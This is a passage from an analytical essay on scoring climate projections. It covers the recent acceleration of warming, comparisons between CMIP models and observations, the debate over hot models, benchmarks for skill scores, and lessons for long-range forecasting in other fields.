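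They tested the adjusted data from 1970 onwards against a straight line in two ways. One test fitted a smooth curve, in which warming speeds up gradually. The other fitted a line with a single bend, placed at whichever date fitted the data best. Because leaving the date open makes it easier to find a bend by accident, they simulated many random records to work out how sharp a bend chance could produce.

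| Dataset | Current rate, smooth curve (°C per decade) | Current rate, single bend (°C per decade) | Date of bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 0.27 | 0.36 | April 2013 |
| NOAA | 0.27 | 0.36 | February 2013 |
| HadCRUT (British) | 0.25 | 0.34 | January 2014 |
| Berkeley Earth | 0.25 | 0.36 | February 2014 |
| ERA5 (European) | 0.29 | 0.42 | February 2014 |

Both tests showed acceleration with at least 98% confidence in every dataset. Without the adjustments, neither reached 95% confidence. Foster and Rahmstorf's headline rate of about 0.35 °C per decade comes from the single-bend model. They considered the smooth curve a poor guide to the current rate because straight lines fitted to moving ten-year windows agreed much better with the single-bend model.

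The evidence that warming has sped up is stronger than the evidence for a rate of 0.35°C per decade. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, called the methods generally sound but pointed out that the tests treat the adjusted data as exact, although nobody can remove El Niño's effect perfectly. Robert Lund, a statistician who co-wrote a 2024 study that found no detectable surge, made the same objection in Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*. When Foster and Rahmstorf left out the hot years 2023 and 2024, the acceleration stayed significant at the 95% level in the NASA and NOAA data but not in the other three datasets.

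The bend falls almost exactly at the end of the slowdown, which is another reason for caution. An El Niño index tracks changes over months and may miss part of a Pacific swing that lasts decades. If such a swing held temperatures down until 2013 and raised them afterwards, some of the apparent acceleration would be a rebound.

*Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* (Tandon, 2026) collected a range of reactions. Claudie Beaulieu, who led the 2024 study, found the agreement between five datasets reassuring but warned that the acceleration might prove temporary. The datasets share many thermometer readings, so their agreement is little evidence that the adjustment for El Niño was right. Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania saw no evidence of acceleration over the past ten years. Hausfather doubted that anyone could confidently choose 0.35 over the 0.27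 that Forster and colleagues estimate for human-caused warming.

The forcing gives a separate estimate of the warming rate. Foster and Rahmstorf cite a study in which human-caused forcing grew by 0.4 watts per square metre per decade in 2000–2009 and by 0.6 in 2010–2019, mainly because aerosol cooling weakened. With λ + κ at 1.93, as in the earlier worked example, the shortcut formula gives warming of 0.21 °C per decade for the first period and 0.31 °C for the second. The formula assumes that the surface responds at once, so the true rate would change more slowly.

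The climate models also show an acceleration. Lenssen used CMIP6 models, excluding those with an implausible transient climate response (TCR), and found average trends of 0.18 °C per decade for 2000–2012 and 0.30 for 2013–2025. Individual simulations varied so much that the two sets of trends overlapped. Warming of about 0.3 °C per decade is therefore to be expected from the models and the forcing, and the rest of the 0.35 may be natural variability. In the American Geophysical Union's *In a first, researchers confirm global warming has accelerated in last decade* (2026), Rahmstorf said that the observations were still within the models' range, though so strong an acceleration was "a bit unexpected".

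### Three generations of models, every start year

Comparing models with observations requires a start year, and choosing a different one can reverse the result. Hausfather avoided the choice by calculating the trend to the present from every start year between 1970 and 2011. The comparison covers CMIP3 (the generation of models used in the IPCC's 2007 report), CMIP5 and CMIP6, with a middle-of-the-road scenario for each.

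| Models | Measured forcing up to | Trend since 1970, compared with observations | Trends over recent decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | 2000 | About the same | Too slow; observed warming exceeds the models' range from start years of 2002–2004 |
| CMIP5 | 2005 | About 10% faster | Too slow; observed warming exceeds the range over the past 18 years |
| CMIP6, all models | 2014 | About 23% faster | Close to observations from the mid-2000s, then slightly too slow |
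| CMIP6, screened by TCR | 2014 | Similar to CMIP5 | Observed warming stays within the range |

The models' range here runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so one trend in ten should fall outside it even if the models are perfect.

The CMIP3 models' close match with observations since 1970 is partly a hindcast, because the modellers already knew the temperatures up to about 2004. Only the later years test the forecast, and in those years the models warmed too slowly. Internal variability also matters more over this shorter period. Modellers ran the CMIP6 models around 2020, so only about five years of observations test them as forecasts.

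The observed trend for 2011–2025 was about 0.4 °C per decade. According to Skeptical Science's version of the article, the CMIP5 models now miss the observations by more than they did in 2012, but in the opposite direction. Hausfather took the earlier slowdown as a warning against reading too much into the new gap. A strong La Niña at the start of the period, in 2011, and a moderately strong El Niño near its end, in 2024, both steepened the trend.

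Extending the comparison to 2026 or 2027 will probably steepen the observed trend further. In July, Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, described one of the fastest-growing El Niños in the modern record, which was likely to raise global temperatures in both years. That would make the older models look even cooler by comparison, for reasons that have little to do with their physics.

### Hot models and how to screen them

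The CMIP6 average warmed too fast because it includes some very sensitive models, which climate scientists call "hot models". Several have an equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) above 5 °C, the top of the IPCC's range. A plain average gives each model equal weight, so it depends on how many research centres submit a sensitive one. With all models included, the CMIP6 average passes 1.5 °C of warming around 2025, while the CMIP3 and CMIP5 averages pass it around 2030.

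The IPCC handled this in 2021 by producing its own warming projections, which combined the models with other evidence and came out close to those of CMIP5. In a 2022 article in *Nature*, Hausfather and other climate scientists suggested a simpler method for researchers who still wanted to use individual models, which was to keep only those with a plausible TCR (1.4 to 2.2 °C, according to Lenssen). TCR works better here than ECS because it includes the effect of ocean heat uptake. The remaining models pass 1.5 °C around 2030 and match the observed trend since 1970.

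That match is weaker evidence than it looks. The IPCC derived its TCR range partly from observed warming, so the screening favours models that agree with the past, and their agreement with that same past is not an independent success. Any error in the range also affects the screening. If natural variability slowed the warming that the IPCC used, the screening would discard some models whose TCR is correct.

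### The argument that the hot models were right

Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming* that this has happened. Using a method called an emergent constraint, they plotted each CMIP6 model's TCR against the warming trend it simulated for a recent period and fitted a line through the points. They then estimated the real climate's TCR by finding the point on the line that matches the observed trend.

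They trained a statistical model to estimate natural variability from maps of surface temperature, then subtracted that estimate. Over 1981–2014, the years an influential earlier study used, natural variability lowered the observed trend by 0.026 °C per decade. Correcting for this raised the estimated TCR by about 0.2 °C. Extending the data to 2024 raised it by roughly another 0.1 °C.

They also used satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance. Models agree fairly well on how fast the total imbalance has grown, but not on how much of that growth comes from changes in absorbed sunlight and how much from changes in thermal radiation. In sensitive models, ice and clouds shrink more, so the planet absorbs much more sunlight, while its warmer surface sends much more heat to space. The satellite data since 2001 look more like the sensitive models.

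| Evidence | Years | Best estimate of TCR |
|---|---|---|
| Surface temperature, unadjusted | 1981–2024 | 1.7 °C |
| Surface temperature, variability removed | 1981–2024 | 1.8 °C |
| Surface temperature, variability removed | 2001–2024 | 2.0 °C |
| Sunlight and thermal radiation | 2001–2024 | 2.4 °C |

After all the corrections, the longer temperature record gives 1.8 °C, the same as the IPCC's best estimate. The case for a higher figure therefore depends on the shorter period and the satellite data. Gyuleva and colleagues proposed a range of 1.9 to 2.6 °C, based on where the temperature and radiation results overlap. The upper limit would have been 2.3 °C if they had used the temperature trend since 1981 to set it. They acknowledged in a conference abstract that estimates from short, recent trends are much more uncertain.

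The satellite evidence has two further weaknesses. First, no model in the study reproduced both the surface warming since 1981 and the radiation trends since 2001, even after the adjustment for variability. When the team used 2001–2024 for both, one family of models reproduced them. Second, falling aerosol pollution also lets the planet absorb more sunlight. If aerosols declined differently in the real world than in the models' scenario, the climate would look more sensitive than it is. Gyuleva and colleagues could not rule this out.

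The news article *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) went further than the study when it reported that the discarded models "were right". Gyuleva and colleagues concluded only that it is becoming harder to exclude sensitive models entirely, and their range still leaves out the hottest models, whose TCR is near 3 °C. The 25% in the article's title comes from comparing 2.25 °C, the middle of the new range, with the IPCC's 1.8 °C.

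Aris also added the 25% to the 2.6 °C of warming that analysts expect by 2100 under countries' pledges, and got 3.25 °C. But nearly 1.4 °C of the 2.6 °C has already happened, and a higher TCR can't change it. Adding 25% to only the remaining 1.2 °C gives a total of about 2.9 °C.

Other scientists welcomed the study cautiously. Trude Storelvmo of the University of Oslo called the approach sound. Drew Shindell of Duke University valued its removal of natural variability but wasn't yet convinced that radiation trends are a good test of models. Gyuleva told Aris that the results needed confirmation from other sources.

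### Critics who say that models still run hot

Roy Spencer, a climatologist at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, has long argued that climate models warm too fast. In *Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025*, Spencer (2026) ranked 34 CMIP6 models and the average of four observational datasets by surface warming trend. Two of the datasets show warming of 0.205 °C per decade. The observations were one place higher than in the previous ranking, mainly because 2024 was so warm.

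Hausfather also finds that observed warming is near the bottom of the CMIP6 range for any start year from 1970 to the early 1990s. Spencer's start year of 1979 is a common choice because satellite temperature records begin then. But if the comparison started in the mid-2000s, the observations would rank near the middle of the range.

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report by Spencer, Curry, McKitrick, the climatologist John Christy and the physicist Steven Koonin. They wrote that models generally show too much warming, both at the surface and in the lower atmosphere, and that overly sensitive models and extreme emission scenarios together exaggerate future warming. More than 85 scientists replied with a review of over 400 pages, in which they judged the report biased and full of errors. Hausfather complained that the report used a supplementary chart from the 2020 study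 of early projections, showing that modellers had overestimated carbon dioxide, but left out the study's main finding that most of the models had performed well.

The claim about the surface is correct for the average of all CMIP6 models since 1970. It applies much less to the IPCC's projections, which have not relied on that average since 2021. It also fits the previous generation of models less well. In an older reply to a similar claim, in Science Feedback's *The rate of warming according to the data is much slower*, Hausfather gave 0.20 °C per decade for the models since 1970 and 0.18 for NASA's observations, an excess of about 11%. The critics have a stronger case about the upper atmosphere. The IPCC's 2021 report also concluded that models had warmed it too quickly over the tropics.

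### A bet with terms fixed in advance

Forecasters can avoid arguments about start and end dates by agreeing on the dates beforehand. In *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, Hansen (2026) contrasted his firm prediction of a record year with Hausfather's 2 June estimate of a 26.6% chance. He wanted both sides to state their physical reasoning so that scientists could learn from the result. But a single year can't settle much, since an event with a 26.6% chance happens about one time in four.

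A challenge from 2008 covered longer periods. In May of that year, a German team led by Noel Keenlyside published a forecast in *Nature* that the world might not warm over the next decade. Unlike the scientists behind the projections discussed so far, the team started from the observed state of the sea surface and tried to predict natural swings in the Atlantic and Pacific, which it expected to temporarily offset the warming from greenhouse gases.

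Six climate scientists, including Rahmstorf and Mann, doubted this and offered a bet on RealClimate. They would pay the team €2,500 if the average temperature of 2000–2010 was no higher than that of 1994–2004, and the team would pay them the same if it was higher. They offered a second bet on the same terms for 2005–2015. They chose the British HadCRUT3 temperature record, proposed a neutral judge, and would have cancelled the bet if a large volcanic eruption or a meteorite cooled the planet.

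Keenlyside's team did not accept the bets. Both later periods were warmer than 1994–2004, so the team would have lost both. The Met Office stopped updating HadCRUT3 in 2014, before the second period had ended, but its successor and the other datasets clearly show that the period was warmer.

The slowdown happened during these same years. A supporter of the forecast who chose the dates afterwards could have pointed to 2002–2011, when the trend was slightly negative, and declared the forecast correct.

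## How should a long-range projection be scored?

Fixing the dates in advance, as the climate scientists who challenged Keenlyside's team did, leaves the scorer one less choice to make. A projection's grade can still change a great deal with each of the scorer's other choices: whether to judge the temperature or the response to forcing, which simple forecast to use as the benchmark, whether to count hindcasts, and which projections to include.

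### The outcome, or the forecast given its scenario

The 1988 Scenario A projection scored 0.38 on warming over time and 0.81 on implied transient climate response (TCR). Mitchell's 1970 forecast scored 0.91 on the first measure and 0.41 on the second. Much of the argument about early climate models is about which of these measures to use.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who studies how governments use science, wanted to compare the predicted temperatures directly with the observed ones. In a 2008 comment that he reposted under Schmidt's 2019 article on the old models, he wrote that the 1988 forecast had "overshot the mark", as had the IPCC's 1990 forecast. He called this "no crime, but a useful data point" about how well climate models predict, and complained that some modellers resisted having their forecasts checked.

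Pielke thought that nobody could predict energy use, policy or technology, so he did not blame Hansen for getting emissions wrong and thought he had been right to offer several scenarios. His method was to wait, find the scenario closest to actual emissions, and compare its temperatures with the record. Scenarios A and B were both close on carbon dioxide, and both projected too much warming by 2007.

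Schmidt argued for scoring a projection's physics separately from its emissions assumptions, as implied TCR does. Some early projections assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020, when the real figure was about 414, and he did not want that error to count against their physics.

Pielke's and Schmidt's methods are more alike than the tone of the dispute suggests, because neither penalises a modeller for failing to predict emissions. Pielke's correction is coarser. Scenario B was the closest of the three to the real total forcing, but its forcing still grew 27% too fast, and his method counts that excess against the model. Schmidt's correction removes the excess but depends on an estimate of the real forcing, which is uncertain because of aerosols.

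Pielke's better argument was that Schmidt could not defend the forecasts of 1988, 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2007 all at once, since they disagreed with one another. They differed in their models as well as their scenarios, so they could not all have been right about the physics. With κ at 0.7, the shortcut formula gives a TCR of 2.3 °C for the 1988 model's equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) of 4.2 °C, and 1.7 °C for the 2.5 °C used in 1990. Both projections passed the implied-TCR test only because its margins are wide.

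He also wrote that the observed record lay outside the range of the three 1988 scenarios, but the observed trend for 1984–2025, 0.23 °C per decade, now lies between those of Scenarios B and C.

A reader who replied to Pielke compared climate projections to a doctor's advice. A doctor might estimate a patient's risk of cancer at zero, one and two packs a day. If the patient then smokes a pack and a half, that doesn't make the estimates wrong. The comparison works for the patient, who is deciding how much to smoke, but not for a hospital deciding how many cancer beds to build, because the hospital also needs to know how much people will smoke.

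The right score for a climate projection depends on who is using it. A government choosing an emissions target needs to know how much warming each path would bring, so the relevant score is for the modelled response to forcing. An engineer designing a sea wall to last until 2080 needs to know the temperature that will actually occur, which depends on what people emit, so errors in the emissions scenario matter as much as errors in the physics.

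Some errors in projected forcing are scientific, so blaming them all on wrong assumptions about society is too generous to the scientists. A forecaster has to estimate emissions, the concentrations they produce, the resulting forcing and the change in temperature, and only emissions depend on human choices. The IPCC's 1990 projection made a scientific error when it overestimated how much carbon dioxide would stay in the air. Implied TCR leaves this error out because it tests only the step from forcing to temperature.

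Future scorers will find this easier to separate. In earlier rounds of CMIP, modellers all used the same prescribed concentrations of carbon dioxide. In the seventh round, CMIP7, models that include a carbon cycle will calculate the concentration from emissions, as Hausfather (2026) explains in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*. Concentrations of methane, nitrous oxide and the halocarbons will still be prescribed.

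### A lower top scenario

The CMIP7 scenarios also show the problem with reading a scenario as a forecast. In 2026 the researchers who design the scenarios lowered the top of their range, and the new highest scenario has about half the carbon dioxide emissions of its immediate predecessor. Hausfather ran the highest scenario from each of the last four generations through the same simple climate model. The three older ones gave 4.6 to 4.9 °C of warming by 2100 and the new one gives 3.3 °C, so the whole drop comes from the scenarios.

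Suppose the world follows the new medium scenario, which continues the policies in place in 2025 and leads to 2.9 °C of warming. Someone in 2100 who treated the previous top scenario, at 4.6 °C, as a forecast would judge it 1.7 °C too hot, even if the model's physics were perfect. Hausfather attributes about 0.7 °C of this gap to progress in cutting emissions. The rest arises because the old scenario described a worst case that was never very likely.

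Scenario designers attach no probabilities to their scenarios and warn against treating the medium one as the most likely, so there is no single forecast of the outcome to score. A scorer can check whether the real temperature fell within the range, but a wide enough range will always contain it. An engineer planning a sea wall still has to decide how likely each path is, or ask someone else to.

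### Which simple forecast to beat

Hausfather and colleagues calculated skill scores by comparing projections with a forecast of no warming, a method from Hargreaves's *Skill and uncertainty in climate models* (2010). Scenario B's trend was 54% too high, so its score should be about 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. The published score is 0.48, a median that allows for uncertainty in the observations.

A forecast of no change is easy to beat when the world is already warming. A stricter test is whether the model did better than extending the recent trend. The observed trend for 1988–2017 was about 0.20 °C per decade, and Scenario B's was about 0.31, or 0.11 too high. The table uses NASA's current temperature record to compare Scenario B with several trends that a forecaster could have extended in 1988.

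| Benchmark | Trend, °C per decade | Error of the benchmark | Scenario B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Trend of the previous 100 years | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Trend of 1958–1987 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Trend of 1970–1987 | 0.18 | 0.02 | about −4 |

Scenario B is more accurate than the century-long trend, roughly as accurate as the 30-year trend and much less accurate than the 18-year trend. The last result is little evidence about the model, because eighteen years was a short record and a forecaster in 1988 had no strong reason to start in 1970. That year looks like the natural starting point only because the warming continued. The score also divides by the benchmark's error, so it becomes extreme when the benchmark happens to be almost perfect.

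Thirty years is a more defensible choice because climatologists commonly use that period to define a normal climate. Scenario B forecast temperature no better than a straight-line extension of the 30-year trend. The model's response to forcing scores better. With the correct forcing, the model would have warmed about 21% too fast, an error of 0.04 °C per decade, and would have scored about 0.58 against the 30-year trend.

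A skill score also depends on its formula. Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2022) use squared errors in *Common Issues in Verification of Climate Forecasts and Projections*, as many weather forecasters do. Squaring the errors raises Scenario B's skill score against a no-change forecast from 0.46 to 0.71. Skill scores are therefore comparable only when they are calculated with the same formula.

For the projections of the early 1970s, extending the recent trend is a weaker benchmark than assuming no change, because the world seemed to have been cooling. Hausfather and colleagues consider the 1970s projections particularly impressive for this reason. Extending the cooling that Benton reported, about 0.1 °C per decade, would have given an error of about 0.27 °C per decade for 1970–2000. Manabe's 1970 projection would score 0.90 against that benchmark, up from 0.84 against no change. The gain would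 be smaller with modern records, which show less cooling than Benton did.

### The case for forecasting no change

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, argued that no change is a hard benchmark for climate models to beat. In *Global Warming Forecasts by Scientists versus Scientific Forecasts* (2007), they checked the IPCC's procedures against general forecasting principles and concluded that its forecasts were not a good basis for public policy. Gavin Schmidt objected in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007) that breaking their rules did not make the IPCC's projections wrong. A forecast of no change while greenhouse gases keep rising also assumes that climate sensitivity is near zero.

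Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), in *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making*, used each year's global temperature since 1850 as the forecast for every later year, up to 100 years ahead, which produced 10,750 forecasts. The average error was 0.18 °C at 20 years and 0.24 °C at 50 years. They thought these errors were so small that a better method would be of little value to policymakers.

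They then compared this benchmark with the IPCC's projected rate of 0.03 °C per year by dividing the sum of the IPCC errors by the sum of the benchmark errors. A ratio below 1 means the IPCC projection had the smaller total error.

| Test | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|
| 1992–2008, forecasting from 1991 only | 0.98 |
| 1992–2008, forecasting from every year in turn | 0.84 |
| 1851–1975, forecasting from every year in turn | 7.67 |

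The first two tests covered horizons of one to 17 years. With satellite temperatures instead of thermometer readings, the ratios were 1.82 and 0.95. In the 1851–1975 test, the horizons ran up to 100 years, and the ratio rose from 1.45 for the first decade to 12.6 for the last.

The 1851–1975 result is dramatic, but it tests a forecast that nobody made. The IPCC projected warming of 0.03 °C per year for a scenario in which forcing grew by 0.61 watts per square metre per decade. Between 1850 and 1975, carbon dioxide added about 0.8 watts per square metre, or 0.06 per decade, and aerosols roughly offset the other greenhouse gases. Green and colleagues therefore applied the IPCC's warming rate to a period when forcing grew about a tenth as fast. They justified this by imagining scientists in 1850 who foresaw exponential growth in greenhouse gases, and they presented the test as an illustration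 of method.

The 1992–2008 test is fairer but short. It begins just before the Pinatubo eruption cooled the planet and ends in a La Niña year. At the IPCC's rate, the planet would have warmed 1.02 °C from 1991 to 2025, and NASA's record shows nearly 0.8 °C. The IPCC's error in 2025 is a little over 0.2 °C, compared with nearly 0.8 °C for the no-change forecast.

Green and colleagues also made their own forecast, that every year for the rest of the century would be within 0.5 °C of 2008. The forecast failed after 15 years, as 2023, 2024 and 2025 were all more than 0.5 °C warmer than 2008.

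### Tests against statistical methods

Robert Fildes and Nikolaos Kourentzes of Lancaster University ran a more demanding comparison in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change* (2011). They doubted the arguments for a no-change benchmark at horizons of 10 to 20 years, and added methods that can follow a trend. One was Holt's method, which estimates the current trend by giving recent years more weight and then extends it. Another was a neural network, a flexible statistical model, which used past temperatures and carbon dioxide emissions.

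The climate model in the comparison was DePreSys, a Met Office version of HadCM3 that starts from the observed state of the atmosphere and ocean. The table gives the average error in °C, and its years are the ones being forecast.

| Method | 1–4 years ahead, 1983–2005 | 10 years ahead, 1992–2007 | 20 years ahead, 1978–2007 | 20 years ahead, 1958–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.116 | 0.202 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
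| Holt's trend | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.306 | 0.355 |
| Neural network with emissions | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.131 | 0.195 |
| DePreSys | 0.067 | 0.127 | – | – |

DePreSys was the best method for the first few years. At ten years its error was 37% smaller than that of a no-change forecast but 44% larger than that of Holt's trend method, so whether it counts as a success depends on the benchmark. Fildes and Kourentzes found that combining the Holt and DePreSys forecasts reduced the error by about 18%, which suggests that DePreSys did not fully capture the trend. They acknowledged that they had fitted and tested this combination on the same years.

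The ten-year comparison uses only 16 overlapping forecasts, all from a period of fairly steady warming, which suits a method that extends trends. At 20 years, with targets going back to 1958, Holt's trend did much worse than a forecast of no change, because it extended earlier warming into the mid-century pause and then extended the pause into the period when warming resumed. A trend forecast is a strong benchmark only while the trend lasts, and forecasters don't know in advance how long that will be.

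Other studies have also found that climate models rarely beat simple methods when forecasting about a decade ahead. Suckling and Smith (2013) tested a set of European decadal hindcasts against an empirical model that adds past temperature changes to the latest observation, and the climate models were not significantly better. In *Can we trust climate models?*, Hargreaves and Annan (2014) saw little evidence of useful skill at this range, although they thought century-long projections of global warming were credible. Over ten years, internal variability is about as large as the forced warming, so even a good model can do little better than a trend.

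Statistical methods have also improved. In *Global and regional long-term climate forecasts*, Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo (2025) compared 13 statistical models on held-back data and combined the best ones for each forecast horizon. Using only temperatures from 1880–2023, they forecast more than 2 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2050 and about 3 °C by 2123, close to a middle-of-the-road scenario in the IPCC's reports.

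Extrapolating the past trend sets a higher standard for climate model forecasts. But it can't replace climate models for a government choosing an emissions target, because it assumes that whatever has driven the trend will continue. An extrapolation has no input for emissions, so it gives the same projection whether the world halves or doubles them.

### Hindcasts and true forecasts

Hindcasts are weaker evidence of a model's skill than true forecasts. Modellers may have tuned the model to temperatures they already knew, and nobody outside the modelling group knows how many versions it discarded because they fitted badly. Scorers are tempted to count hindcasts anyway because there are many more of them than true forecasts.

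Fildes and Kourentzes thought deliberate adjustment was unlikely to be a big problem with models this complex, and Hargreaves and Annan add that it is hard to tune such a model to many observations at once. Both arguments are somewhat convincing for maps of rainfall or winds, but less so for global temperature, because it is a single curve that every modeller knows.

A hindcast is more informative when the model fails, because tuning gives the model an advantage and a poor result despite it is strong evidence of a problem. DePreSys also had the actual greenhouse gas concentrations for the years it was forecasting, which Holt's method did not, so its loss to Holt's method at ten years is even stronger evidence.

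Statistical methods can also perform well on past data and badly afterwards. Fildes and Kourentzes tested a second neural network that used only temperatures, and it had the smallest ten-year error of any method over 1968–2007. They then used all the methods to forecast from 2007, and the table compares these forecasts with NASA's record.

| Method | Change from 2007 to 2017 | Change from 2007 to 2027 |
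|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| Holt's trend | +0.30 °C | +0.52 °C |
| Neural network with emissions | +0.16 °C | +0.35 °C |
| Neural network, temperatures only | −0.04 °C | −0.35 °C |
| Observed | about +0.26 °C | about +0.5 °C by 2025 |

The method that did best in the 40-year test then forecast cooling. Holt's trend has been close so far, although it did worse than a no-change forecast in the longer 20-year tests. A single starting year is too little evidence to rank the methods, but it does show that past fit can be a poor guide to future accuracy.

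Models can also be tested against ancient climates. Modelling centres usually simulate the last ice age only after they have finished developing a model, so those simulations cannot have influenced its design. Hargreaves and Annan report that models reproduce the broad pattern of ice-age temperatures but differ substantially from the evidence, and from one another, in particular regions. This comparison tests how much a model's climate responds to a large change in forcing, but not how quickly, because the ice-age climate had thousands of years to adjust.

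Hargreaves argued that if an early forecast had skill, we can reasonably expect today's more advanced models to do at least as well. This is plausible, but newer models are not always better at projecting the global average. The CMIP6 average has overshot the warming since 1970 by more than the CMIP5 average has. A good score for an old model supports the basic physics it shares with newer models, but is much weaker evidence for the treatment of clouds and aerosols that modellers have added since.

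### Which projections to count

Scoring only the famous forecasts of 1988 and 1990 would suggest that models projected too much warming, while scoring only Sawyer's would suggest that they were superb. The conditions that Hausfather and colleagues set for inclusion guard against this, but they exclude any forecast without stated carbon dioxide concentrations, however clear it was about warming. For some papers that did qualify, Hausfather and colleagues had to read numbers off printed graphs. Hargreaves and Annan mention that limited archiving prevented a detailed analysis even of the 1988 forecast.

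Unpublished projections are harder to allow for. A researcher in 1975 whose model gave an absurd result might have decided not to publish it. One way to judge the risk is to calculate how many such projections it would take to change the conclusion. The 17 scores for warming over time average 0.70. Seven unpublished projections, each no better than a forecast of no change, would bring the average down to 0.50. Seven would be a lot for a field in which only eleven papers up to the early 1990s met the conditions, though a few are easy to imagine.

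How the published projections are counted matters less. Leaving out Scenarios A and C, which Hansen's group designed as extremes, raises the average to 0.73, and so does leaving out only Rasool and Schneider's projection.

The small number of independent tests is a more serious limit. Risbey and colleagues define skill as a property of a system that makes many forecasts, and say that calling a single forecast skilful is not strictly meaningful. The 17 projections share authors and assumptions, and they all cover the same few decades on one planet. If an unusual swing in the Pacific had slowed warming over those decades, it would have shifted nearly every score in the same direction.

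### What each score tests

Climate scientists commonly divide the uncertainty in a projection into three parts. Initial conditions are the state of the ocean and atmosphere at the start, which determines when natural swings such as El Niño occur. The scenario covers future emissions and other forcings. Model structure covers errors in how the model represents physical processes such as clouds and ocean mixing. Fildes and Kourentzes list more sources, including errors in the temperature data and computer code.

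The three parts matter at different times. Risbey and colleagues illustrated this with a simple statistical model in which temperature fluctuated around a steady warming of 0.02 °C per year. They made 150 forecasts of 20 years each. Forecasts that started from the correct state but left out the warming beat a forecast based on the average past climate for about five years, then lost their advantage. Forecasts that included the warming but started from random states had no skill at first and gained it steadily as the warming accumulated.

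Natural swings heavily affect a ten-year score, while a 30-year score depends mostly on forcing and the climate's response to it. Pielke and the journalist John Tierney compared IPCC projections with the temperatures of 2000–2007, and Schmidt and Rahmstorf (2008) replied that eight years of data mostly reflect short-term variability.

| Score | Initial conditions | Scenario | Model structure |
|---|---|---|---|
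| Temperature over about 10 years, started from observations | Tested | Small effect | Partly tested |
| Temperature over 30 years or more | Small effect | Tested | Tested, mixed with the scenario |
| Implied TCR over 30 years or more | Small effect | Mostly removed | Tested |
| Hindcast with measured forcing | Small effect over long periods | Removed, apart from errors in the measurements | Tested, but modellers knew the answer |

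By the end of the century, the choice of scenario and the climate's response contribute about equally to the uncertainty in projected warming. In Hausfather's calculations, the central estimates for the seven CMIP7 scenarios run from 1.6 to 3.3 °C in 2100, a spread of 1.7 °C. For the medium scenario alone, uncertainty about the climate's response gives a range of 2.2 to 3.9 °C, which is also 1.7 °C wide.

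All of these scores are for global average temperature. Fildes and Kourentzes also compared climate models with measured temperatures at six places, including Athens and Khartoum, and found that the models' ten-year errors were 2.7 times as large as those of a forecast of no change. The test was harsh because the simulations did not start from observed conditions, and a model that is always two degrees too cold in Athens fails it even if it warms at the right rate. Even so, a good global score doesn't show that a model is accurate for a particular city.

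### A procedure

1. Write down the years, the temperature record and the benchmarks before calculating anything. Allow at least 30 years where possible.
2. Set conditions for which projections to include, apply them to everything published, and list what you had to leave out and why.
3. Score the projected temperature under the scenario that the forecasters considered most likely. If they did not choose one, say that they made no forecast of the outcome.
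4. Score the warming per unit of forcing separately. Where the records allow, check the step from emissions to concentrations as well.
5. Use two benchmarks, no change and the trend of the 30 years before publication.
6. Keep the years before publication out of the main score.
7. Give the error as a percentage with its direction and its uncertainty, because a skill score hides whether a forecast was too warm or too cool.

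The IPCC's 1990 projection is a useful test case if its Business-as-Usual scenario is taken as the forecast. It overestimated the rate of warming from 1990 to 2017 by 37%, which gives it a score of 0.63 against a forecast of no change. Against a continuation of the previous 30 years' trend, about 0.13 °C per decade, it scores slightly below zero, so extrapolating the trend would have been slightly more accurate. The model's warming per unit of forcing was about 12% too low, and with the right concentrations, and therefore the right forcing, it would have scored about 0.6 against the same trend.

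## What can this record say about long-range forecasts in other fields?

Climate projections are among the few long-range forecasts that researchers have checked carefully. Judging what their record means for economics, technology or politics requires evidence about forecasts in those fields, and there isn't much of it. Luke Muehlhauser looked for it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives seven reasons why he learned little from past forecasting exercises. The climate record avoids some of these problems but not others.

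| Obstacle | How the early climate projections compare |
|---|---|
| Forecasts are too vague to judge | Minor problem: they give temperatures for particular dates |
| The data needed to check them are missing or unreliable | Minor for temperature, larger for forcing, because of aerosols |
| Forecasters don't quantify their confidence | Serious problem: few early papers gave probabilities |
| No simple method exists for comparison | Minor problem: a scorer can use no change or the past trend |
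| Forecasters have weak or unclear incentives to be accurate | Partial problem: nobody had set a date for checking |
| Studies can't show why some forecasts did better | Partial problem: separate scores for forcing and response help, but the sample is small |
| Past forecasts may differ from the ones people need now | Serious problem |

Muehlhauser's examples show how unusual the climate record's precision is. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't define "reliable". A 1980 forecast predicted that 400 cities would pass a population of one million by 2000. Although it gave a number and a date, researchers who tried to check it had to estimate the answer from figures for other years.

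The early projections did not include probabilities, so we can measure how far they missed but not whether the forecasters were well calibrated, meaning that things they called 90% likely happened about 90% of the time. Someone who has to act on a forecast needs to know both.

### Expert forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran one of the few long-range exercises that avoided most of these problems. In 1988 he asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, for the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if a test explosion backed it. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Some forecasters specialised in the subject and the rest were well-educated generalists.

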